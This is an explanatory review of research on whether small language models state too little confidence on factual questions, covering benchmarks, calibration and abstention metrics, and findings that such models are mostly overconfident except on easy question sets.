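# Underconfidence in small language models on factual questions, and whether confidence-aware prompting corrects it

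## What does it mean for a small language model to be underconfident?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Small language models can run on a phone, a laptop or a modest server, and companies also sell them as the cheapest tier of a paid service. They get some factual questions wrong, so users have to decide which answers to trust. A model's confidence helps with that decision only if it matches how often the model is right. An overconfident model presents wrong answers as certain, whereas an underconfident model gives right answers a low confidence score, words them doubtfully, or replaces them with "I don't know". Users then discard good answers or check them unnecessarily.

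### Which models count as small

Researchers measure a model's size in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but they have not agreed on how many a small model can have. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) reports published upper limits of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, while *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting a small model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition.

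If "small" is defined by the hardware a model can run on, the definition changes as hardware and model design improve. Google's Gemma 4 family, released in April 2026, includes models with an effective 2 and 4 billion parameters that run offline on phones. Two months later, Apple announced an on-device model with 20 billion parameters, which stores all of them in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

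A range of about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters covers nearly all of these. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) across the same range. Companies' cheapest tiers, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, belong in the same discussion because people choose them for similar reasons. But their makers seldom disclose their size, so results on them are of little use for studying how confidence changes with parameter count.

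Shen gives the usual reasons for choosing a small model: confidential data that must stay on private machines, devices with no connection, and budgets too small to pay for every query. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) cautions that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, since logs, poor disk security and telemetry can still expose data. Confidence matters more offline, because a phone without a signal cannot send a question the small model is unsure about to a larger one.

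### Factual questions and the sets that test them

A factual retrieval question has one checkable answer. In a closed-book test, a model must answer from what it learned in training, while in a grounded test it must find the answer in documents it is given. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models on both and found that they can be good at one and poor at the other. GPT-5 mini scored 58.3% with supplied documents and 16.0% on closed-book questions; the full GPT-5 scored 69.6% and 55.8%. The two tests use different tasks, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but GPT-5 mini trailed the full model by much more on the closed-book test.

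The same few question sets recur in research on confidence. Four of them can test recall with no options to choose from:

- SimpleQA, from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has 4,326 short questions. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, so it is hard by design.
- SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed wrong labels and near-duplicates; the original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.
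- PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), has 14,000 questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.
- TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, assembled, has 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts. It comes with evidence documents, which closed-book tests leave out.

Others offer options:

- SciQ is a set of 13,700 science exam questions that Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, obtained from crowd workers.
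- ARC-Challenge holds grade-school science questions that two simple algorithms both got wrong, as Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, describe.
- TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions on which popular misconceptions point to a false answer. Researchers often use its multiple-choice form.
- *MMLU-Pro* (2024) gives ten options per question and leans on college-level problems. It demands more reasoning than its predecessor, MMLU, which makes it a less pure test of recall. Its test set has 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

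Multiple-choice questions make confidence harder to interpret because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A stated confidence of 10% is therefore too low even for a model with no idea of the answer. The order of the options can also distort measured accuracy. Shen found that the TruthfulQA version in his pipeline listed the correct option first in all 817 items, so a model that always picked "A" would have scored 100%. He shuffled the options before testing.

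### How a model's confidence shows

The survey *Confidence as Control* (Li, Zhou and colleagues) uses "confidence" for any signal of reliability that a system can act on. The simplest for a user is stated confidence, the number a model writes when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right. It requires only a text interface and a model that can follow the format. Shen could recover a usable number from Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models he tested, only 71.6% of the time, but a missing number is a formatting failure, not a sign of doubt.

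A model can also express confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models ten phrases to choose from, each tied to a range, so that "Unlikely" meant 30 to 40% and "Almost certain" meant 90 to 100%. Ordinary hedges such as "I think" and "possibly" have no fixed ranges, and there is no sharp line between hedging and abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query, and partial abstention as declining but then offering a guess anyway. Benchmark scores can hide hedging. SimpleQA's rules give full credit to a reply that contains the right answer and nothing contradicting it, so a hedged correct answer can score as well as an unhedged one.

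Two other signals of confidence, token probability and agreement between repeated answers, do not depend on what the model writes about itself. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer. For an answer of k tokens, researchers often take the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k), so that long answers do not score lower merely because of their length. Many commercial services do not expose these probabilities. Measuring agreement does not require them, but it takes more computation. Wei and colleagues asked a model the same question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as its confidence.

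These signals can differ widely for the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both stated confidence and token probability, and found that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher. Anyone who describes a model as underconfident therefore has to specify which signal they mean.

### Measuring stated confidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, then of all the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right. The common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's mean confidence, conf(b), with the share of its answers that are right, acc(b). They then average the differences, weighting each bin by n(b), the number of answers in it:

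ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The vertical bars discard the sign. Suppose one model writes 70% beside every answer and is right 9 times in 10. Its ECE is |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20. Another model also writes 70% every time and is right 5 times in 10. Its ECE is |0.50 − 0.70| = 0.20 as well, though the first model's numbers are too low and the second's too high. For this reason Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, report a signed measure next to ECE:

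signed confidence gap = mean confidence − accuracy

The model that is right 9 times in 10 is underconfident, with a gap of −0.20, and the other is overconfident, with a gap of +0.20. A low ECE rules out a large gap in either direction, but a high ECE is evidence of underconfidence only if the gap is negative.

The signed gap can also be misleading, because opposite errors cancel. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 50%, and gets seven right in each group. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero. But the model is overconfident on the first ten answers and underconfident on the other ten, which gives it an ECE of 0.20.

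Neither measure shows whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That is the job of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the right one has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are tied)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer got a higher confidence score than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that gives 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Gemma 3 12B came close to this in Shen's tests. It got 89.2% of ARC-Challenge right with an ECE of only 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence scores were almost no help in picking out the answers to check. Rescaling the scores would not have changed that, because AUROC depends only on their order.

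### Measuring abstention

Once a model may decline to answer, accuracy needs a companion figure. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that accuracy on answered questions alone ignores the correct answers a model loses by declining to answer. The first SimpleQA results, from 2024, include an example with two cheap models. Claude 3 Haiku answered 24.7% of the questions and was right on 20.6% of those, while GPT-4o mini answered 99.1% and was right on 8.7%. Haiku was much more accurate on the questions it answered, but GPT-4o mini answered more of the whole set correctly, 8.6% to 5.1%. Haiku may have held back wrong answers, right answers, or a mixture, and these figures don't show which.

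To find out, researchers need the answers the model did not give. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, get them by making the model guess after it has abstained. Every question then has a candidate answer, right or wrong, that the model either gave or withheld, and three measures follow:

correct-answer retention (CAR) = right answers given / all right candidates

error capture rate (ECR) = wrong answers withheld / all wrong candidates

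abstention informedness (J) = ECR + CAR − 1

J is 1 when a model withholds all of its errors and nothing else. It is 0 when abstention is unrelated to correctness, as when a model answers everything (CAR 1, ECR 0) or nothing (CAR 0, ECR 1). J alone therefore cannot show whether a model abstains too much. CAR can, although some forced guesses are right by luck, especially in multiple choice, and not because the model has learned the fact.

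### Two kinds of underconfidence

Underconfidence can mean that a model's stated confidence is lower than its accuracy, which gives a negative signed gap. It can also mean over-abstention, where the model withholds answers that would have been right, which gives a low CAR. A model can have one problem without the other. The table shows results for two invented models, each asked 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
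|---|---|---|
| Right candidates among 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Questions answered | 100 | 10 |
| Right among those answered | 80 | 8 |
| Mean stated confidence when answering | 60% | 95% |
| Signed confidence gap | −0.20 | +0.15 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CAR | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| ECR | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| J | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Model A understates its reliability but withholds no answers. Model B's stated confidence is too high, yet it withholds 42 of the 50 answers it would have got right. A prompt that raised stated confidence would bring A's closer to its accuracy but make B more overconfident. Permission to say "I don't know" would not help B give more of the correct answers it withholds.

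Some researchers use the term over-abstention more broadly. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) counts every abstention on an answerable question, whether or not the model would have answered it correctly. Model B over-abstains on 90 out of 100 questions by that count, but it would have answered 48 of those incorrectly. The stricter count, which includes only the 42 questions it would have answered correctly, is the relevant one for underconfidence.

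Even the stricter count does not prove that a model's confidence is too low, because abstaining also depends on the answering threshold, the confidence above which a model, or the system around it, gives an answer. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the model's confidence is accurate. The model will withhold every answer it is 70% confident in, although seven in ten of those answers would have been right. Whether that is a fault depends on how heavily a wrong answer should be penalized. Wei and colleagues suggest a score of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds p / (1 + p). If p is 9, the break-even point is 90%, and an answer at 70% confidence loses 2 points on average, so the model should abstain. If p is 1, the break-even point falls to 50%, and the same answer gains 0.4 points on average,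 so the model should give it.

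## How confident do small models say they are?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, most of the confidence ratings that small models gave were between 80 and 100%, even on question sets where most of their answers were wrong. The models were mostly released in 2024 and 2025, and nearly all were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests.

### The same confidence at every size

In August 2026, Shen published the widest comparison by model size, covering eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered 2,288 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, for a total of 25,168 predictions. A single prompt asked for both the letter of the answer and a whole number for confidence. Shen used 200 questions from each dataset to fit corrections and computed the results on the rest.

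Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both question sets. Accuracy varied far more, as four of the 22 results show.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | ARC-Challenge | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

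Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, ECE on ARC-Challenge fell from 0.497 to 0.023. It would be easy to conclude that the larger model is a better judge of its own answers, but higher accuracy alone can produce a fall of this size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the simplest case. If a model attaches the same confidence q to every answer and is right on a share a of them, then

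ECE = |a − q|

If confidence q is fixed at 0.90, an accuracy of 33.7% gives an ECE of 0.563 and an accuracy of 91.8% gives 0.018. These values are close to what Shen measured. Shen also attributes the better calibration of larger models to their accuracy rising toward a fixed level of confidence, not to more hedging.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but the direction is clear in most of his results. Gemma 3 1B was overconfident on ARC-Challenge, where its accuracy was near chance and its median confidence was at least 80%. The direction is unclear only where accuracy is close to stated confidence. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, had an ECE of 0.023 on ARC-Challenge, so its mean confidence was at most 2.3 percentage points above or below its accuracy.

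The four models below 2 billion parameters also had AUROC values close to chance, from 0.477 to 0.531 across the two question sets. Checking their low-confidence answers first would barely help a user find errors. The 14B model had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.655.

Shen also tried a second wording of the prompt on three of the models, using TruthfulQA. Median confidence was 0.90 to 0.95, while accuracy ranged from 27 to 78%. This makes it less likely that the high confidence came from the prompt's wording, though Shen tested only two wordings and all of his questions were multiple choice.

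### Questions without options

Small models can report high confidence even when they must answer from memory instead of choosing from a list. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 open-ended TriviaQA questions, with predictions registered in advance. The models answered each question and then gave their confidence as a percentage. On average, 91.7% of the readable numbers were 95 or higher. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never gave a number below 50 in more than 500 answers each.

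AUROC in Cacioli's test ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, a little better than in Shen's. The few answers below the ceiling tended to be wrong more often, but confidence scores that are nearly always the same are of little use to a system that has to decide which answers to show. The models also gave slightly lower confidence on questions that more of them got wrong, with a correlation of 0.50 between difficulty and mean confidence. Cacioli takes this as a sign that the models have some information about difficulty that is mostly not reflected in the confidence they state.

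*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) reports a more extreme result for the on-device model of roughly 3 billion parameters that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. On questions from TriviaQA and Global-MMLU, the model's mean stated confidence was 98.8%. Its ECE was 70 percentage points, which implies that it got about 29% right, and its AUROC was 0.47. Three other models of 3 to 4 billion parameters had ECEs of 54 to 65 points on the same questions. The scoring required an exact match after normalization, which can mark differently worded right answers as wrong and so exaggerate the gap between confidence and accuracy. Pandey and colleagues also note that a large ECE is partly an automatic result of confidence that barely varies, and they give more weight to the AUROC. Fifteen visible features of the answers, including hedging and length, also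 did little to separate the model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) is the main source for comparing small models with much larger ones on open questions. The longer version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, covers nine models and three question sets. Results for two of the sets follow.

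| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 67.4% | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 0.799 | 75.5% | 0.153 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 0.799 | 70.1% | 0.230 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 81.1% | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 89.7% | 0.071 |

GPT-4o has a much lower calibration error than the 8B and 9B models on SimpleQA, again mostly because it knows more answers. Its ECE was 0.35 lower than that of Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy was 0.30 higher. If both models were overconfident throughout, GPT-4o's stated confidence was only about 5 points lower. That estimate is approximate because the accuracy figures count questions that the models did not attempt.

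Yang and colleagues remove the effect of accuracy more carefully. They reweight the more accurate model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other model's, then recompute ECE. They applied this to small and large models from the same family, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In 53% of the comparisons of stated confidence, the model that originally had the lower ECE no longer did after reweighting. An ECE table is therefore weak evidence that small models are worse at judging their own answers, even when it is good evidence that their stated confidence is too high.

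Larger models do not always have a lower expected calibration error (ECE). *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE on PopQA of 0.492 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.647 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Chhikara's exact values also depend on his prompt, which contained six worked examples with confidence scores. Plain facts, such as the capital of France, had scores of 81 to 91, and the two questions without a firm answer had 25. A model that imitates these examples will give a score near 90 to anything that looks like a plain fact. That would make it more overconfident on SimpleQA, but on an easy set it could keep the model's stated confidence below its real accuracy.

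### Confidence in its own answer

Some of this confidence seems to come from the answer being the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The only difference between the two conditions was whether the answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. Models rated the same answer as more likely to be right when it appeared in their own turn, by an average of 8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 12 for Gemma 3 4B and 20 for Qwen3 4B. The averages cover all four options of each question, including the wrong ones, so they do not measure how overconfident a model is in the answers it would choose.

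Zhao and colleagues found something similar inside Qwen2.5 3B. They took wrong answers that the model had rated highly, and selected cases where replacing the answer with the true one lowered the model's tendency to write a high number. Replacing it with a plausible but wrong answer lowered that tendency by about as much. In these cases, at least, the model's high confidence depended on its original answer being present, and whether the replacement was true made little difference.

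### Harder and easier question sets

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (May 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers. Its main results on confidence come from five instruction-tuned models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions per set under several versions of the prompt and was then asked, in a follow-up message, to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

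On MMLU-Pro, the models answered only 16 to 29% of the questions correctly, and their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. In the follow-up, the models gave their confidence as a percentage instead, and every model was still overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy changed by less than 10 points for four of the five models. For Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 60 to 32 points, but that result comes from only one version of the prompt, because the others produced too few readable numbers.

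The results on four easier sets look more favorable to the idea of underconfidence. There the study reports the difference between two errors:

ECE difference = ECE of stated confidence − ECE of token probability

The ECE of stated confidence minus the ECE of token probability was positive for all five models on MMLU-Pro, at 0.29 to 0.58. On the easier sets, this difference was typically near zero or negative for each model, with individual results from about −0.32 to +0.30. A negative difference means that stated confidence was closer to accuracy than token probability was. It does not mean that stated confidence was too low, because ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. For example, if a model is right on 80% of its answers, states 90% each time, and has a token probability of 99%, the two ECEs are 0.10 and 0.19. The difference is −0.09, yet both signals are too high.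 If the same model instead states 60% and has a token probability of 85%, the difference is +0.15, although its stated confidence is 20 points too low.

The paper recommends that researchers also report a signed gap, but its tables give signed gaps only for MMLU-Pro, so they don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident on the four easier sets. Of those four, only ARC-Challenge tests facts. The others involve identifying the sentiment of a film review, identifying the topic of a news story, or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

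### Faults that look like too much or too little confidence

A measurement error can make a model look overconfident or underconfident when it is neither. A hypothetical model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and states 90% confidence in every answer has a true signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) of +0.10.

Suppose first that 20 of its replies contain no readable number. Recording those as zero lowers mean confidence to 72% and changes the gap to −0.08, which makes an overconfident model appear underconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, one version of the prompt got a readable confidence from Mistral 7B on only 20.6% of ARC-Challenge questions. Moving the instruction before the question raised that to 100%, and asking for a percentage with the original version raised it to 77.6%. Shen refers a question to a human when the model's reply can't be parsed, which is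 sensible in use but makes a formatting failure look like caution.

Leaving out the missing replies is safer, though it can still shift the result. In Cacioli's test, the confidence number was unreadable for 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that is right 70% of the time would have a measured accuracy of about 68%. This adds 2 points of apparent overconfidence, far too little to explain gaps of 20 points or more.

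When Cacioli replaced the percentage with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models stopped answering the questions properly. Their accuracy fell from 59–76% to below 5%, so any confidence measured with that prompt would be a poor guide to how the models normally behave.

Scoring can go wrong even when the model answers normally. The five models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* averaged 79.6% on ARC-Challenge when they were not prompted to reason. When they were prompted to think step by step, measured accuracy fell to 14.2%, because the scoring program read only the first character of each reply and the replies began with words such as "The" or "Let". Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised the figure to 75.5%, and having each model add a single letter after its reasoning raised it to 80.8%. With the faulty scoring,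 the invented model's gap would grow from +0.10 to about +0.76. This error did not cause the MMLU-Pro gaps, because the averages leave out the step-by-step prompt.

By contrast, the ordering fault that Shen found in TruthfulQA can inflate accuracy so much that a stated confidence of 90% looks too low.

Token probability brings a further ambiguity, because researchers use the term for two quantities. For a multiple-choice answer ℓ*, one is the raw probability of that letter as the first token of the reply. The other divides it by the total probability of all the valid letters:

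raw = P(ℓ*)

normalized = P(ℓ*) / Σ P(ℓ), summed over the valid letters ℓ

If a model gives "B" a probability of 0.09, the other letters 0.01 between them, and words such as "The" the remaining 0.90, its raw confidence in B is 9% and its normalized confidence is 90%. The raw figure makes the model look extremely unsure, but it is low because the model would probably have started with a sentence instead of a letter. Across 125 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the choice of definition changed ECE by 0.149 on average. The largest change was for Mistral 7B on film reviews, where ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the normalized one. Claims of underconfidence based on raw first-token probabilities therefore need checking against the normalized ones.

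### What this leaves of the claim

A model that states 90 to 100% confidence in nearly every answer can be underconfident on average only if its accuracy is even higher. Few of the small models came near that accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B did on ARC-Challenge, where the gap between its confidence and accuracy was at most 2.3 points. On SimpleQA, PopQA and MMLU-Pro, the error was around 50 points or more, and on MMLU-Pro, where signed gaps are available, it was always overconfidence. It is therefore wrong to describe the confidence small models state as generally too low, and a prompt designed to raise it would make most of their confidence estimates less accurate.

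Averages could still hide some right answers given with low confidence, but there could be few of these in Cacioli's test, where only about 8% of the readable confidence scores were below 95. The more common problem for a user is that right and wrong answers come with the same high score.

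## When is stated confidence too low, and do larger models differ?

Models' stated confidence is too low mostly on easy questions, where their accuracy can exceed even the high numbers they usually give. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show a similar pattern, called the hard-easy effect. People's confidence changes less than their accuracy as difficulty changes, so they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found this effect in language models as well.

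### How noise produces the effect

The simplest explanation is regression to the mean. A model can only roughly estimate how hard a question is, so its confidence stays closer to the average than its accuracy does.

Suppose a model faces equal numbers of easy questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 55% of the time. It correctly identifies which kind it is facing three times in four. Its accuracy on the questions that look easy to it is then

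0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85%

and on those that look hard it is

0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 95% = 65%

Suppose a model gets 85% of answers right when it states 85% confidence and 65% right when it states 65%, so it is perfectly calibrated. A researcher then sorts the questions by their real difficulty. On the easy questions, the model stated 85% three times in four and 65% otherwise, which averages 80%, but it got 95% right. On the hard questions, its stated confidence averaged 70% and it got 55% right. The signed gaps (stated confidence minus accuracy) are −0.15 and +0.15, even though the model made the best use of what it could tell about each question.

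Most real models also tend to give high confidence ratings. If this one added 10 points to every rating, its gap on the easy questions would shrink to −0.05 and its gap on the hard ones would grow to +0.25. Adding 15 points or more would eliminate the underconfidence.

Other evidence also suggests that models judge difficulty poorly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, found that they could identify the hardest tasks, but their difficulty ratings for the other tasks were only weakly related to how often they succeeded.

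### Eleven models on easy and hard sets

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Across six question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% right. That average depends on the mix of questions. Most models were overconfident on LSAT-AR, which contains logic puzzles from a law school admission test. Ten of the eleven were underconfident on SciQ and on SAT-EN, which contains reading questions from a college admission test. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model of known size.

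A comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, from the same family, suggests why.

| Question set | 8B confidence | 8B accuracy | 8B gap (points) | 70B confidence | 70B accuracy | 70B gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 94.5% | 91.1% | +3 | 94.7% | 95.4% | −1 |
| SAT-EN | 85.5% | 83.8% | +2 | 85.8% | 91.9% | −6 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 86.0% | 69.3% | +17 | 90.6% | 78.6% | +12 |
| LSAT-AR | 88.8% | 33.7% | +55 | 89.5% | 38.4% | +51 |

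On three of the four sets, the two models stated almost the same confidence. The larger model was underconfident on SAT-EN because it got more questions right. The smallest gaps between confidence and accuracy are weak evidence that a model is over- or underconfident. SAT-EN had only 173 questions after cleaning, so chance alone could produce the 8B model's 2-point gap, and the 70B model's 1-point gap on SciQ is no more reliable.

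Some of the other models stated much lower confidence. OpenAI's o3 averaged 75.6% confidence on SAT-EN but answered 97.7% of the questions correctly. It was underconfident even on the logic puzzles, with 81.5% confidence and 96.5% accuracy, because questions that most of the chat models got wrong were easy for o3.

Smaller models can be underconfident too. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest tier at the time, stated 84.4% confidence on SciQ and answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. On the reading questions, its mean confidence was 67.5% and its accuracy was 88.4%, so it was 21 points underconfident. Its mean confidence on the logic puzzles was almost the same, at 67.4%, but its accuracy was 29.1%, so it was 38 points overconfident.

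The prompt may partly explain the low stated confidence. On multiple-choice questions, models had to assign every option a probability and make the total 100%, so any probability they gave to other options left less for their top choice. The prompt also included an instruction to give "special consideration" to how confident they should be. Models asked for a single confidence number might give a higher one.

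Rounding could explain some of the smaller gaps, but not a gap of 20 points. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings cluster on a few round numbers. A model that chooses either 90 or 95 will slightly understate its accuracy when it is right 97% of the time.

The researchers also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Those replies would probably show the most doubt, but they are a very small share of the tens of thousands collected.

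For GPT-4o and the two Llama models, token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence. This does not show that the models were more certain than they stated, because they wrote out their reasoning before giving the answer letter. Once the reasoning has named an answer, the matching letter is almost certain to follow.

### A test where only difficulty changes

Reading questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty but keeps the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states how likely its prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth; a wider margin makes the question easier.

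US Social Security life tables supply the true probability. For a person of sex s who has reached age a, a prediction of k years with a margin of r is right with probability

p(k, r | a, s) = Σ Sᵢ(a, s) × qᵢ(s), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance of living from age a to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at age i after reaching it.

With a margin of 1 year, the models' mean stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, mean stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

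LifeEval is also useful for comparing models because their accuracy was similar, ranging from 48.4% to 54.5%. Even the best possible predictions would have scored only 56.8%. Differences in calibration therefore come mainly from the confidence the models stated. The study measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope near 0 means that confidence closely tracked difficulty, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly changed.

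| Model | Type | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Chat | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.053 |

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. Size alone seems to have mattered less. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but its slope was only slightly lower and its ECE was higher.

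Some models may have remembered the life tables. Using another model as a judge, the researchers found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Memory does not explain the result for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because only one of its replies showed such evidence. On the questions where it showed no sign of recall, its slope was still 0.177, compared with 0.990 for Claude 3 Haiku. Those two models differ in size, age and training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these caused the difference.

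It is also unclear how far the result applies to factual questions. LifeEval questions state the margin, so their wording indicates that "within 20 years" is easier than "within 1 year", whereas a question about an obscure painter contains no similar cue to its difficulty.

### Does size change stated confidence?

The claim that small and large models differ dates back to at least 2024, when a workshop paper, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, reported that larger models were underconfident on simple tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while small models were overconfident at every difficulty level. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) repeats the distinction. But the Llama results above suggest that this difference may largely reflect accuracy. A small model gets fewer questions right, so fewer question sets are easy enough for it to show underconfidence.

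In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had models answer ten questions at a time and estimate how many they had got right. Llama 3 8B got 73.5% of high school biology questions right and estimated 85.5%. On expert-level physics, it got 34.4% right and estimated 81.1%, so its accuracy fell by 39 points but its estimate fell by only 4. Confidence also changed little with accuracy in two larger models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, but it changed more in GPT-4o.

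In HaluEval, another set in the study by Michael and colleagues, models rate ready-made answers. About 52% of the answers are correct, so accuracy is the same for every model. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 71.2% confidence and the 70B model 63.7%, so the larger model's confidence was closer to its accuracy. But Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 95.7%, higher than Claude 3 Haiku's 88.7%, and o3 averaged 53.8%. Confidence varied more across all the models than between the two Llamas. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) likewise found almost no relationship between model size and confidence ratings on hard tasks, with a correlation of −0.08.

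How a model was made small may also affect its calibration. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (ICML 2026) compared several ways of reducing a model's ability, including using fewer parameters, degrading part of its stored knowledge, and quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. In some ranges, models stayed confident after losing much of their ability. Partial or outdated knowledge caused more overconfidence than complete ignorance. Anyone who compresses a model to fit it on a phone should therefore test the compressed version, because the original's calibration may not carry over.

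### Reasoning models and factual recall

Reasoning models did well on LifeEval, but they are not always good judges of what they know. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four such models from late 2024 and early 2025 as well calibrated at knowledge retrieval. That holds for ARC-Challenge and a selection of MMLU subjects, where all four got more than 90% right. On SimpleQA, a purer test of recall, all four scored below 40% and were overconfident.

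For three of the models, calibration error fell almost linearly as accuracy rose across the five question sets. This is expected when a model's stated confidence barely changes from one set to another. The correlation was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.69), which was also the best calibrated model overall.

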